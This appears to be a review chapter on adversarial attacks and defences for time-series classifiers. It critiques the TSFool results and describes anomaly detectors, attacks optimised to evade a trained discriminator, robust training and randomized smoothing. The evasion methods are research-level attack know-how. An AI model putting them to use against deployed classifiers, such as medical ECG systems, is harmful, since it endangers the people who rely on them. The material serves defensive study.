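This is hard to reconcile with the first set of results. If HopSkipJump flipped all 74 correct predictions on ECG200, it must also have fooled the LSTM on the seven targets, which are among those 74. The same goes for GunPoint, ItalyPowerDemand and ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect. Its success rate on the other six datasets would have to average about 72% for the plain average over all ten to be 83.22%.

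Boundary Attack's success rate on the targets halved, from 79.01% to 39.32%, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump both use random steps, but chance alone is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so something else may have changed between the two runs.

The inference still seems more likely than not, because sixteen exact matches would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. If it is right, one can estimate what share of predictions each attack flipped. Let A be the clean accuracy and E the reported rate, and suppose the attack flips the same share s of right and wrong predictions. Then

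E = sA + (1 − s)(1 − A), so s = (E − (1 − A)) / (2A − 1).

Boundary Attack's 68% on ECG200 becomes (0.68 − 0.26)/0.48, or 87.5%. HopSkipJump's average over the six datasets becomes about 99%, compared with 90% for TSFool, so HopSkipJump would be the more successful attack.

TSFool's rate doesn't need this correction, because the classifier labels all its targets correctly before the attack. TSFool has the highest reported rate on six datasets, five of which have two classes. Its advantage in success rate may therefore come largely from how success is counted.

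### Few pairs, many copies

TSFool's success rate counts altered copies of time series. Wang and colleagues report 3,220 copies across the ten datasets, but these probably come from only 161 pairs of series, with 20 nearly identical copies per pair, so they are far from independent.

The 100% success rate on GunPoint comes from 80 copies of only four pairs. An attack that worked on half of all pairs would succeed on four out of four about 6% of the time. The 88.33% on MiddlePhalanxOutlineAgeGroup is 53 of 60 copies, made from three pairs, and on ECG200 the attack succeeded on 132 of 140 copies, made from seven pairs. Testing twenty copies of each pair shows how reliably the noise crosses the boundary once the search has stopped next to it, but gives little evidence of how many other time series the attack would work on.

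The timing has the same problem. At 0.023 seconds per copy, a pair takes about 0.46 seconds. Per original series, TSFool is slower than FGSM, DeepFool, PGD and AutoAttack, and about 27 times as fast as HopSkipJump, not 500 times. This comparison is somewhat unfair to TSFool because it divides the time spent building the automaton among very few pairs. The extended version takes about 0.05 seconds per series.

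### Averages without the extremes

Wang and colleagues call their averages "modified means". These match their results for individual datasets if one drops the highest and lowest values for each measure and averages the other eight. Dropping those two values barely changes TSFool's average success rate, but it changes the ranking by camouflage.

| Attack | Reported coefficient | Plain mean | Median |
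|---|---|---|---|
| TSFool | 0.8147 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.8872 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.8788 | 0.865 | 0.878 |

HopSkipJump's reported value should probably be 0.8827, with two digits swapped.

The trimming helps TSFool because it removes a coefficient of 1.60, on DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup. The only other dataset where TSFool's average exceeds 1 is ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, at 1.13, and both results are partial failures by Wang and colleagues' standard.

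TSFool's coefficient has a lower median than HopSkipJump's and is lower on six of the ten datasets. So TSFool's series are usually better camouflaged, but sometimes much worse. An attacker could avoid some of the bad cases by calculating a series' coefficient before using it.

Wang and colleagues also group the datasets by both measures of imperceptibility. They call a result excellent if the perturbation ratio is below 10% and the coefficient is below 0.8, and reasonable if the ratio is below 20% and the coefficient is below 1. TSFool is excellent on five datasets, compared with two each for HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack. In their table, all three attacks are at least reasonable on eight datasets, although they say TSFool leads on this count too.

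### Attacking every test series

The extended version of TSFool attacks all test series, as the baselines do, which avoids the problem of a few pairs producing many copies. Its success rate was 83.93%, its perturbation ratio 10.71% and its coefficient 0.7789, all unweighted means. The comparable figures for the standard version are 87.78%, 5.52% and 0.875.

An average change of 10.71% is more than twice HopSkipJump's plain mean of 4.06%. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the extended version beats all the baselines in general, because of its success rate and coefficient.

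The success rates are again hard to compare. The extended version reaches 92% on ECG200 and 91.07% on MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect, far above the LSTMs' clean accuracy of 74% and 63.92%. Many of its successes must therefore be series that the LSTMs already mislabelled and still mislabel after the attack. This makes sense, because the attack moves each series towards one that the LSTM mislabels. If the inference is right, the baselines lose credit for the same series.

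On ECG200, the classifier made 26 errors before the attack and 92 after it, so the attack caused errors on at least 66 of the 74 heartbeats that had been labelled correctly, or 89%. The same calculation gives an average of at least 86% on the six datasets with two classes, compared with an estimated 99% for HopSkipJump. The extended attack works on most series, so the classifiers are vulnerable to it, but it probably doesn't succeed more often than the best baseline.

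### Baselines on default settings

Wang and colleagues ran the baselines with the library's default settings, which give FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. This is three times the budget Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used.

A budget of 0.3 is modest on some datasets and very large on others. FGSM moves nearly every measurement by the full 0.3, so its perturbation ratio shows how large 0.3 is compared with the range of the data. The ratio is 8% on CBF and 72% on ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, where the outlines barely differ from one another. These three attacks might have fooled the LSTMs with a fraction of the budget, so TSFool's smaller changes are weak evidence that the other attacks need larger ones.

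DeepFool has no perturbation budget. On ItalyPowerDemand, it reached a success rate of 96.50% with changes that averaged 68% of the range. AutoAttack, which included DeepFool, reached only 83.58% on the same dataset, presumably because it had to stay within its budget of 0.3. The two rates are not directly comparable because only AutoAttack had a budget.

AutoAttack was also incomplete. The library's standard version combines PGD, two versions of an automatically tuned PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Wang and colleagues used only PGD, one of the tuned versions and DeepFool. This can't have mattered much on the four datasets where AutoAttack already matched clean accuracy, but it may have on the others.

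The TSFool paper gives the ℓ2 formula for C&W, but its code runs the library's ℓ∞ version with the default maximum of ten iterations. C&W's success rate on ProximalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup was 37.56%, which may be due more to the short search than to the LSTM's robustness.

HopSkipJump had generous settings by comparison. By default it runs for 50 rounds and tries 100√t directions in round t, which takes about 24,000 queries per series, plus those for bisection. Ten rounds would take about 2,200, so an attacker who accepted a somewhat larger change to the series could reduce its time of 12 seconds considerably.

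Wang and colleagues tested other settings on ECG200 in 16 experiments and found the defaults best or close to best in 13. The three exceptions were the experiments that varied the budgets of FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which determine how large those attacks' changes are.

### Replication and a better test

No one seems to have independently replicated TSFool. Kroll tested five attacks on all 128 UCR datasets in 2025, but TSFool wasn't one of them. Wang and colleagues have published their trained LSTMs and code, so anyone could settle the question about the success rates by rerunning HopSkipJump on ECG200 with the true labels and counting how many of the 74 correct predictions it changes.

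A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. For an attack that searches for small changes, let mᵢ be the size of the smallest change it finds that makes the classifier mislabel series i. The accuracy at budget ε is then

A(ε) = the share of all test series that the classifier labels correctly at first and for which mᵢ > ε.

At a budget of zero, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. Samples the classifier already misclassifies count as errors at every budget, so an attack's result doesn't depend on what it does to them. Experimenters repeat fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, at several values of ε.

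Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten series correctly. Attack 1 needs changes of 0.05 on four of them and 0.6 on the other four, while attack 2 needs 0.2 on all eight.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack 1 | Accuracy under attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

With no limit on the size of the changes, both attacks succeed on all eight series, and attack 2 makes smaller changes on average (0.2 compared with 0.325). But if only changes of up to 0.1 go unnoticed, attack 1 is the greater threat, which a single success rate and a single average would not show.

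The curve also helps check the attack itself. If accuracy stays high even when the budget covers the whole range of the data, the attack has probably missed adversarial examples that exist, as iFGSM did on PowerCons.

A sound evaluation of TSFool would run every attack on the same series, keep one altered version of each, and base error margins on the number of original series. It would report the size of the change for successful attacks only, because an attack that returns the original series unaltered when it fails lowers its own average. It would also report the number of queries and the total time, including the time to build the automaton, and repeat the comparison on more accurate classifiers.

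## Detecting adversarial time series, from 2020

A detector is a second model that labels each incoming series as normal or altered, so that a defender can stop altered series before they reach the classifier. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, point out that a defender can add a detector to a finished classifier, whereas adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked series, takes a lot of computation.

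### Fluctuation and entropy

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*, Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020) presented a detector that learns what unmodified series look like and flags outliers. It describes each series by two measures from the study of chaotic systems, detrended fluctuation and sample entropy.

Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far a series strays from its local trends. It first subtracts the mean x̄ from every value and keeps a running total:

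yₜ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₜ − x̄).

It then cuts the running total into windows of w time steps and fits a straight line to each. If ŷₜ is the height of the fitted line at step t, the fluctuation is

F(w) = √((1/T) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²),

which is the typical distance between the running total and its lines.

For example, the series (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) has the running total (1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0). Both four-step windows of the total are straight lines, so F(4) is 0. Adding the sawtooth (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …) to the series bends the lines slightly and raises F(4) to about 0.045.

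Sample entropy measures how often similar stretches of a series continue in a similar way. Two stretches of w values match if their values at every position differ by less than r, usually a fifth of the series' standard deviation. Let B be the number of matching pairs, and A the number that still match when each stretch is one value longer. The sample entropy is

SE = −log(A/B).

It is 0 if every match survives and 0.69 if half of them do.

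FGSM with ε = 0.1 can move two equal values 0.2 apart. In a z-normalised series, r is also about 0.2, so the attack can break many matches, especially where the series is flat. In an example from Kim and colleagues, BIM raised the sample entropy of a series from 0.08 to 0.30, so the share of surviving matches fell from 92% to 74%. The fluctuation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11, perhaps because rapid ups and downs largely cancel out in a running total.

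A one-class support vector machine (SVM) then draws a boundary around the measurements of the unmodified training series and flags any new series that falls outside it. Abdu-Aguye and colleagues report up to 97% accuracy against FGSM and BIM on the UCR datasets.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar describe the test in more detail in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had made the altered series to fool their ResNet. The SVM was configured for about 10% outliers in its training data, so it should flag roughly 10% of normal series by mistake. Some tests mixed equal numbers of normal and altered series, while another had two altered series for every normal one.

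The mix affects the accuracy. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 10% of the normal series would score 95% on the equal mix and 96.7% on the other. One that flagged everything would score 50% and 66.7%. The best result, 97%, is therefore about as high as this design can be expected to reach, but it comes from a single favourable dataset. The measures gave unusable values on 13 of the 85 datasets, possibly in part because sample entropy has no finite value when no matches remain.

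### Recurrence plots

In 2023, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar replaced the two measures with a picture. A recurrence plot compares every time step with every other:

R(t, u) = |xₜ − xᵤ|.

A flat series (0, 0, 0, 0) gives a plot of zeros. Adding a sawtooth changes the series to (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and the plot to a checkerboard of 0 and 0.2. A small change to the series leaves a local pattern in the plot that image processing can detect.

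The detector makes two more versions of the plot, one by opening, which removes small bright spots, and one by closing, which fills small dark gaps. Both operations should change the plot of a normal series very little. The detector then adjusts all three plots for local brightness and contrast, and summarises the distribution of each plot's values with two numbers. The resulting six numbers go into a one-class SVM with the same settings as before.

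This method gave usable values on all 85 datasets and ranked above the 2020 detector against FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. But Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar report only ranks, not the share of attacks each detector caught or the number of normal series it flagged.

The new detector computed its features 3.65 times as fast as the 2020 detector on average. Its advantage shrinks as the series get longer, because the plot of a series with T values has T² entries. A heartbeat from ECG200 produces 9,216 entries, while the longest series in the archive, with 2,709 values, produces about 7.3 million. The new detector was slower than the 2020 detector on the dataset with the longest series.

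Real sensors are noisy, so a useful detector must tell attacks from harmless noise. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar added random noise as strong as the attacks and plotted the resulting features for two datasets, where the noisy series formed their own group. This is encouraging, but the detector flags anything unlike its training data, so it might well flag these noisy series too.

In all these tests, the attacker didn't know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar left adaptive attacks (those designed with knowledge of the defence) and the C&W attack to future work.

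### TSFool against four anomaly detectors

Wang and colleagues tested whether four general anomaly detectors, none trained on attacks, would flag TSFool's series. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered series that the detector flags. A low score is good for the attacker. TSFool's scores ranged from 0.047 to 0.118, compared with 0.245 to 0.378 for PGD. C&W did better than TSFool on one detector.

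These scores are low even for PGD. Suppose a test has 100 normal and 100 altered series, and the detector wrongly flags ten of the normal ones. The scores would then mean that the detector caught 15 to 26 of the altered series if PGD altered them, but three to seven if TSFool did, which is fewer than the ten normal series it flagged. The result shows that TSFool's series don't look like outliers, but the detectors are a weak test because they miss most PGD attacks.

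TSFool's success here makes sense, because a mixture of two similar series from the same class should look fairly typical, and the noise TSFool adds is tiny by default. For the same reasons, it might evade the 2020 detector, whose measures respond to roughness.

A detector trained on TSFool's output could look for the opposite sign. Averaging two recordings reduces their measurement noise. If the noise in the two is independent and equally strong, a mixture has

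√((1 − α)² + α²)

times as much. That is 0.82 at α = 0.2 and 0.71 at α = 0.5, so a series that TSFool has moved a long way may be suspiciously smooth. The masked noise at its default size would do little to hide this.

### Changes that follow the trend

Kim and colleagues used the same two measures as the 2020 detector but gave their detector more information. They calculated the measures for several window lengths and trained an ordinary SVM on both normal and attacked series. They then examined what made the attacks detectable.

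FGSM and BIM allow the same change at every time step. A change of 0.1 hardly shows on the steep side of a wave, but it can dominate a nearly flat stretch. These attacks also change far more values than necessary. When Kim and colleagues undid about half of BIM's changes to one series, the network still misclassified it.

Their own method, the trend-adaptive interval attack, addresses both problems. It penalises large changes where the original series is flat, and confines the changes to short intervals that strongly affect the classifier's output. In one example, it changed five of 128 values and left both measures at their original 0.08.

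An attack that changes only a few values can still be detected. SparseFool, an attack from image research, altered only four values of the same series but put no limit on the size of each change. The detector flagged the result. Sample entropy stayed at 0.08 while the fluctuation rose to 0.12, so the two measures respond to different faults.

The table shows averages for three kinds of network. Detection accuracy is the share of normal and altered series that the detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Success with the detector is the percentage of altered series that pass the detector and fool the classifier.

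| Network | Measure | FGSM | BIM | Trend-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Detection accuracy | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional | Detection accuracy | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| LSTM | Detection accuracy | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Fully connected | Success with the detector | 6.1% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
| Convolutional | Success with the detector | 6.2% | 16.2% | 52.9% |
| LSTM | Success with the detector | 6.4% | 15.3% | 44.4% |

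The detection figures here come from the paper's table of 55 datasets. One passage in the text gives lower averages (0.83 for FGSM and 0.79 for BIM), but another roughly agrees with the table. Kim and colleagues seem to have listed only datasets where detection was better than chance, so the averages for the whole archive may be lower.

Most of the improvement comes from confining the changes. On the convolutional network, penalising changes in flat stretches reduced the accuracy of detecting BIM from 0.81 to 0.69. Selecting intervals alone reduced it to 0.65, and using both reduced it to 0.64. BlackTreeS had likewise evaded an autoencoder by changing few positions.

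Kim and colleagues measured success rates with a detector trained on series from all three attacks. The new attack still succeeded on 41% to 53% of series, which is stronger evidence than a test against a detector not trained on it. Their formula conditions on a series passing the detector, so the denominator would exclude series that the detector caught. However, their description suggests that they divided by all altered series, as in the table above, and so do the rates of zero for attacks that the detector seems to have caught entirely.

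The results for ECG200 are harder to interpret. Against the LSTM, the detection accuracy for FGSM was 0.50, the same as guessing, yet FGSM succeeded on only 14% of the heartbeats when the detector was in place. The attack may have failed to fool the LSTM, or the detector, which was trained on three attacked versions of each series, may have flagged most heartbeats, including normal ones. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the detector is a good defence or rejects nearly everything.

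### Training an attack against a detector

An attacker can also take the detector into account when computing the attack. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) first trained a discriminator, a neural network that estimates the probability D(x) that someone has altered the series x. They started with strong attacks, which are easy to recognise. Each time the discriminator's accuracy was above 90%, they weakened the attack by a fifth and continued training on the weaker version. Eight such cuts reduce the attack to about a sixth of its original strength.

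They then froze the discriminator and ran an attack that maximises

L(f(x), y) − α log D(x).

The first term is the classifier's loss, as in FGSM. The second grows as D(x) falls, so increasing it makes the discriminator less likely to flag x as adversarial. The weight α sets the importance of avoiding detection. Another version uses the harmonic mean of the two losses, which needs no weight.

Sokerin and colleagues measure efficiency as one minus the classifier's F1 score on the attacked series, and concealability as one minus the discriminator's F1 score. The table shows the averages of both over six UCR datasets and four types of network.

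| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Attack with a smoothness penalty | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Concealed attack, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Concealed attack, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The concealed attack gives up some efficiency and gains much more in concealment. The efficiency figures include errors the classifier makes anyway.

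The same discriminator guides the attack and evaluates it, which makes the concealability scores optimistic. Sokerin and colleagues also chose the settings and stopping point of each attack by its final score. They don't report retraining the discriminator on the concealed series, although a defender who discovered the attack would probably do so. The experiment shows that an attacker can evade a known, fixed detector, but how long the advantage would last is unknown.

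Kim and colleagues trained their detector on series generated by the new attack, but they didn't optimize the attack to lower the detector's score. A complete test would alternate between retraining the detector and optimizing the attack against it until neither improved much.

Passing the discriminator doesn't mean the change is small, either. The iterative FGSM in this experiment doesn't limit the total change, so 40 steps of 0.03 could move a measurement by as much as 1.2. The claim that people would also overlook the changes is based on a few plotted examples.

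The method worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that slightly changes one measurement at a time in random order. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that the discriminator couldn't detect a regular pattern in these changes, so it did little to guide the attack. If so, ordinary SimBA attacks may already be hard for this kind of detector to detect.

### Screening a whole dataset

Instead of blocking altered series, a defender can switch to a classifier that handles them better. Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, propose a system that does this in three stages:

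1. It estimates what share of an incoming dataset is altered.
2. If it finds an attack, it decides which of two groups the attack belongs to. One contains gradient methods such as FGSM and BIM, and the other contains methods such as DeepFool and Boundary Attack.
3. It looks for the most similar dataset in a library, takes the three networks that best resisted such attacks there, trains them on the new data and keeps the best.

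The first stage has two detectors. One uses the Fourier transform, which splits a whole series into waves of different frequencies, and the other uses wavelets, which also show where in the series a frequency occurs. Each detector flags series that deviate too far from clean training data, and the system takes the higher of the two percentages flagged. It treats the dataset as clean if that figure is below 13% and as fully attacked if it is above 87%.

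Kocal and colleagues tested the system on six multivariate datasets with seven attacks. It recognised 40 of the 42 fully attacked datasets. Both failures involved DeepFool, which makes especially small changes. On NATOPS, a dataset of hand signals, the system flagged 22 of 180 series before any attack and 28 after DeepFool, so the two cases were almost indistinguishable.

It also classified one of the six clean datasets as fully attacked, because the Fourier detector flagged every series in it. Two other clean datasets reached 12.2%, just under the threshold, which Kocal and colleagues had chosen using validation data from the same six datasets. One false alarm in six is a poor rate, though six datasets are too few to estimate it well.

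The second stage identified the group correctly about 89% of the time. Kocal and colleagues report that the whole system used 78% less computation than an exhaustive search and performed within about 2% of the best available network.

Judging a whole dataset is easier than judging a single series, because an error rate of 12% per series hardly matters when nearly every series in an attacked dataset is flagged. But an attacker who altered only five heartbeats in a hundred could stay below the 13% threshold. Kocal and colleagues say that the system remains reliable against adaptive attackers, but they tested it only with seven standard attacks that were not adapted to its detectors.

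### Explanations as a check

A person could also examine the reasons for a label. Some systems pair the classifier with an explainer, which highlights the time steps that most influenced the label. If the classifier labels a heartbeat "infarction" but the explainer highlights a stretch irrelevant to that diagnosis, a doctor may suspect an error or tampering.

Ordinary attacks tend to disturb the explanation. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* gives a reason in a theorem about one-step attacks like FGSM. Under certain conditions, the importance that the explainer gives to points outside the intended region is, on average, at least

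c · ε · (d − k),

where d is the number of values in the series, k the number inside the region and c a positive constant. Even if each outside point attracts only a little importance, the total grows with the length of the series.

The paper's own attack, TSEF, has white-box access to both the classifier and the explainer. It selects connected stretches of the series and changes the strength of different frequencies within them, so that the classifier outputs a chosen wrong label while the explainer still highlights the evidence for the original label.

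On LowVar, a simulated dataset, TSEF produced the chosen label for 84.8% of the series and PGD for 84.6%. The highlighted points matched the intended region better with TSEF, which scored 0.845 to PGD's 0.258, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The gap was smaller on another simulated dataset, where TSEF scored 0.661 and PGD 0.484.

An explanation that looks right is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered the series. Checking explanations may still expose an attacker who ignores the explainer or has no access to it. TSEF also had a fairly large perturbation budget, a tenth of each series' range. For a heartbeat that spans four standard deviations, that is 0.4, four times the usual ε of 0.1. A high matching score doesn't mean a doctor would accept the explanation, particularly since the highlighted evidence supports a different label from the classifier's.

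### False alarms and adaptive attackers

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a detector would be useful. An accuracy of 0.62 on equal numbers of normal and altered series could mean that the detector catches 34% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of normal series, or that it catches 62% and wrongly flags 38%.

In practice, altered series are probably rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose an attacker alters 100 of 100,000 heartbeats, and a detector catches all 100 but also flags 10% of the normal ones. About 1% of its 10,090 alarms are real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half would be real, but a detector strict enough to reach that rate would usually miss more attacks. A useful evaluation therefore fixes the false-alarm rate and reports the share of attacks caught at that rate.

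The UCR datasets are often too small to confirm a low false-alarm rate. Even if a detector flagged none of ECG200's 100 unmodified test heartbeats, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

The evaluation should also assume that the attacker knows the detector and adjusts the attack to it. An altered series should count as a success only if it evades the detector and is misclassified.

An attacker may also get several attempts. If a detector catches 90% of altered series and the attacker can submit 20 independent versions, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. TSFool's 20 nearly identical copies would help much less, because a detector would tend to catch all of them or none. Repeated alarms might also alert the defender, so testers should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

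## Robust training and certified bounds, from 2020

A defender can also modify the classifier so that small changes to a series no longer alter its label. Adversarial training does this by training the classifier on attacked series. It often helps, but it does not guarantee protection against untried attacks. A certified defence guarantees protection against any attack that stays within a stated distance of the original series, called the certified radius.

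### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training series. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, and the average is over the training series x with their labels y. Each training step first perturbs the series to approximate the inner maximum, usually by running PGD against the current network, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed series. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

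Ordinary and adversarial training can produce different weights. Suppose one set of weights has an average loss of 0.2 on unmodified series and 0.9 under attack, while another has 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary training would select the first set, while adversarial training would select the second despite its slightly higher loss on unmodified series.

The inner maximum covers only changes within the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm, and a spike of height 1 arrives one step early. Two measurements then change by 1, so training never penalises the network for mislabelling the result, though the network may still label it correctly. PGD also finds the worst change only approximately, so a stronger attack may succeed even within the budget.

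### Aligning crystals at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber before they can damage the machine. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles. To find that range, operators rotate the crystal and watch two radiation monitors. At the right angle, radiation near the crystal usually falls and radiation at the absorber peaks. A convolutional network labels overlapping time windows of the two signals as "channeling" (the right angle), "partial well" (a shallower, unwanted effect) or "no channeling".

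Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how easily noise could mislead this network. They had no malicious attacker in mind and used attacks to find the worst plausible noise. The change at time t in channel c, in standard deviations of that channel, is

0.10 · uₜ + 0.02 · vₜ,c,

where every u and v lies between −1 and 1. Both monitors respond to the same beam, so they share the first term. The second is separate electronic noise. The researchers chose the two sizes from the noise in normal recordings, as a cautious upper limit.

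The attack can change each value by up to 0.12, but its changes to the two channels can differ by at most 0.04 at any moment. This makes it hard to imitate channeling, which moves the two signals in opposite directions. Without the 0.04 limit, the attack changed the label of 33% of the test windows, compared with 21% with it.

The attack also has to account for preprocessing. The system z-normalises every window before the network labels it, so the network's real inputs always have mean zero and standard deviation one. An attack that alters the normalised values directly can change that mean or standard deviation and produce an input that no signal could cause. Such an attack appeared to leave only 9.5% of the labels unchanged. When Fink and colleagues checked its results against the full system and the real budget, 76.7% of the labels were unchanged.

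They then continued training the network on PGD examples generated as it trained. The table gives its accuracy on unmodified windows and the share of the 296 test windows whose label PGD did not change.

| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Half the budget | Full budget | Twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| Retrained | 94.3% | 91.9% | 86.2% | 57.8% |

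Retraining protected about 20 more windows at the full budget and about 55 more at twice the budget. The retrained model classified only one more unmodified window correctly, so it is safer to say that retraining did not reduce accuracy on those windows. Both training and testing used PGD, so the gain against other attacks could be smaller. The robust figures also count a window as safe if its label was wrong before the attack and stayed wrong.

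An operator looks at a run of labels, so a single error might not matter. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for one disturbance that would make the network misclassify many consecutive windows. A measurement that appears in several windows had to keep the same altered value in all of them. On one recording, they optimised the disturbance over windows 190 to 205 and changed the network's label from "channeling" to "partial well" throughout that region. An operator relying on those labels could have missed the correct angle and had to repeat the scan.

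The persistence is not very surprising, because neighbouring windows share all but one time step. But the researchers show it on only one recording, which they chose because it contained all three classes, so we don't know how often it would happen.

### Choosing the changes to train on

Researchers have tried training on perturbations that suit time series better than those made by PGD. Wang and colleagues retrained their ECG200 network on series made by TSFool and compared it with one retrained using PGD. The two networks had about the same error under attack, but error on unmodified heartbeats fell after retraining with TSFool and rose after retraining with PGD.

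The fall in ordinary error makes sense because TSFool moves each target towards a heartbeat that the network mislabels. Training on the result with the true label therefore also makes the network more likely to label that heartbeat correctly. However, the result comes from one network and one dataset, with only 100 test heartbeats. TSFool normally takes its pairs from the test set, and if the retraining did so too, the network would have been trained on near-copies of the heartbeats it was later tested on.

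Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, who built the attack along a random alignment, also developed a training method that allows for shifts in time. In Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, the inner attack has no fixed budget. Their method, RO-TS, instead subtracts a penalty for distance:

max over δ of [ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x, x + δ) ].

A larger λ keeps the altered series closer to the original. D comes from the global alignment kernel. DTW uses only the cheapest alignment of two series, while the kernel adds up all of them:

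k(x, z) = the sum over all alignments π of exp(−d_π(x, z)/ν), and D = −ν · log k.

The distance under alignment π is d_π, and ν controls how much alignments with larger distances count. For example, the series (0, 1) has three possible alignments with itself, with distances 0, 1 and 1. With ν = 0.1, D is about −0.00001, almost equal to the DTW distance of 0. With ν = 1, it is −0.55. A negative distance is odd but harmless here, because training uses only how D changes. D changes smoothly with the series, whereas DTW can switch suddenly from one best alignment to another.

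Computing the kernel exactly takes time proportional to the square of the series length, so RO-TS estimates it from a random sample of alignments. The gradient of log k contains 1/k, so noise in the estimate of k can bias the gradient. If k is 1 and the estimates are 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, they are right on average, but their reciprocals average 1.33. RO-TS reduces this error by keeping a moving average of its estimates. The researchers say they sampled 15% of all alignments. This can't be literally true, since even two series of 30 time steps have more than 10²¹ alignments.

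Belkhouja and colleagues compared RO-TS with training on series attacked by FGSM and PGD, and tested both approaches against FGSM, PGD and random noise. RO-TS gave higher accuracy in most cases. This is surprising because the other networks had trained on the attacks used in the tests. Those networks trained on a dataset with attacked series added, whereas RO-TS updates its attack throughout training, which may explain part of the gain.

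A fairer comparison replaced the alignment distance with Euclidean distance and kept the rest of the RO-TS procedure. The Euclidean version was clearly worse on three datasets, including ECG5000, and about as good on others, such as SyntheticControl. This comparison is better evidence that the alignment distance helps. The main experiments did not include attacks that shift a series in time, where the alignment distance should help most.

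TSA-STAT, by Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limits how much an attack may change a series' summary statistics. These are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). The attack minimises the change in these statistics together with a term that favours a chosen wrong label. It builds the altered series with a polynomial such as

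x′ₜ = aₜ + bₜxₜ + cₜxₜ²,

and it can use one set of coefficients to attack many series.

Belkhouja and Doppa claim to prove that polynomial transformations can produce adversarial examples that no additive perturbation can. This can't be true for a single series, because the difference between any two series of equal length is an additive perturbation. Polynomials are more flexible when one transformation has to work on many series, since the change depends on each series' values.

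Summary statistics also ignore the order of the measurements. The two three-beat series in the discussion of DTW contain the same values, so their summary statistics are identical, although only one has regular gaps. A budget based on these statistics therefore has the same flaw as a DTW budget.

Training on TSA-STAT's series raised accuracy on unmodified data in some cases, from 90% to 97% for one network on SyntheticControl and from 83% to 96% for another on ChlorineConcentration. Training on FGSM, PGD or C&W series tended to lower it. Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that these attacks had pushed some series into another class, so the networks trained on wrong labels. That is possible, but adversarial training can lower accuracy even when every label is right, as the example with two sets of weights shows. At CERN, PGD retraining did not lower accuracy.

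### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certified radius. It adds noise to many copies of a series, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent at each time step. The original classifier usually needs training on noisy series first, or it will label the copies badly.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

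R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value stays below 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

This number can be derived by assuming a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the original input. The standard deviation here is 0.5, so the distance is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so a curved one can't make the label change at a smaller distance.

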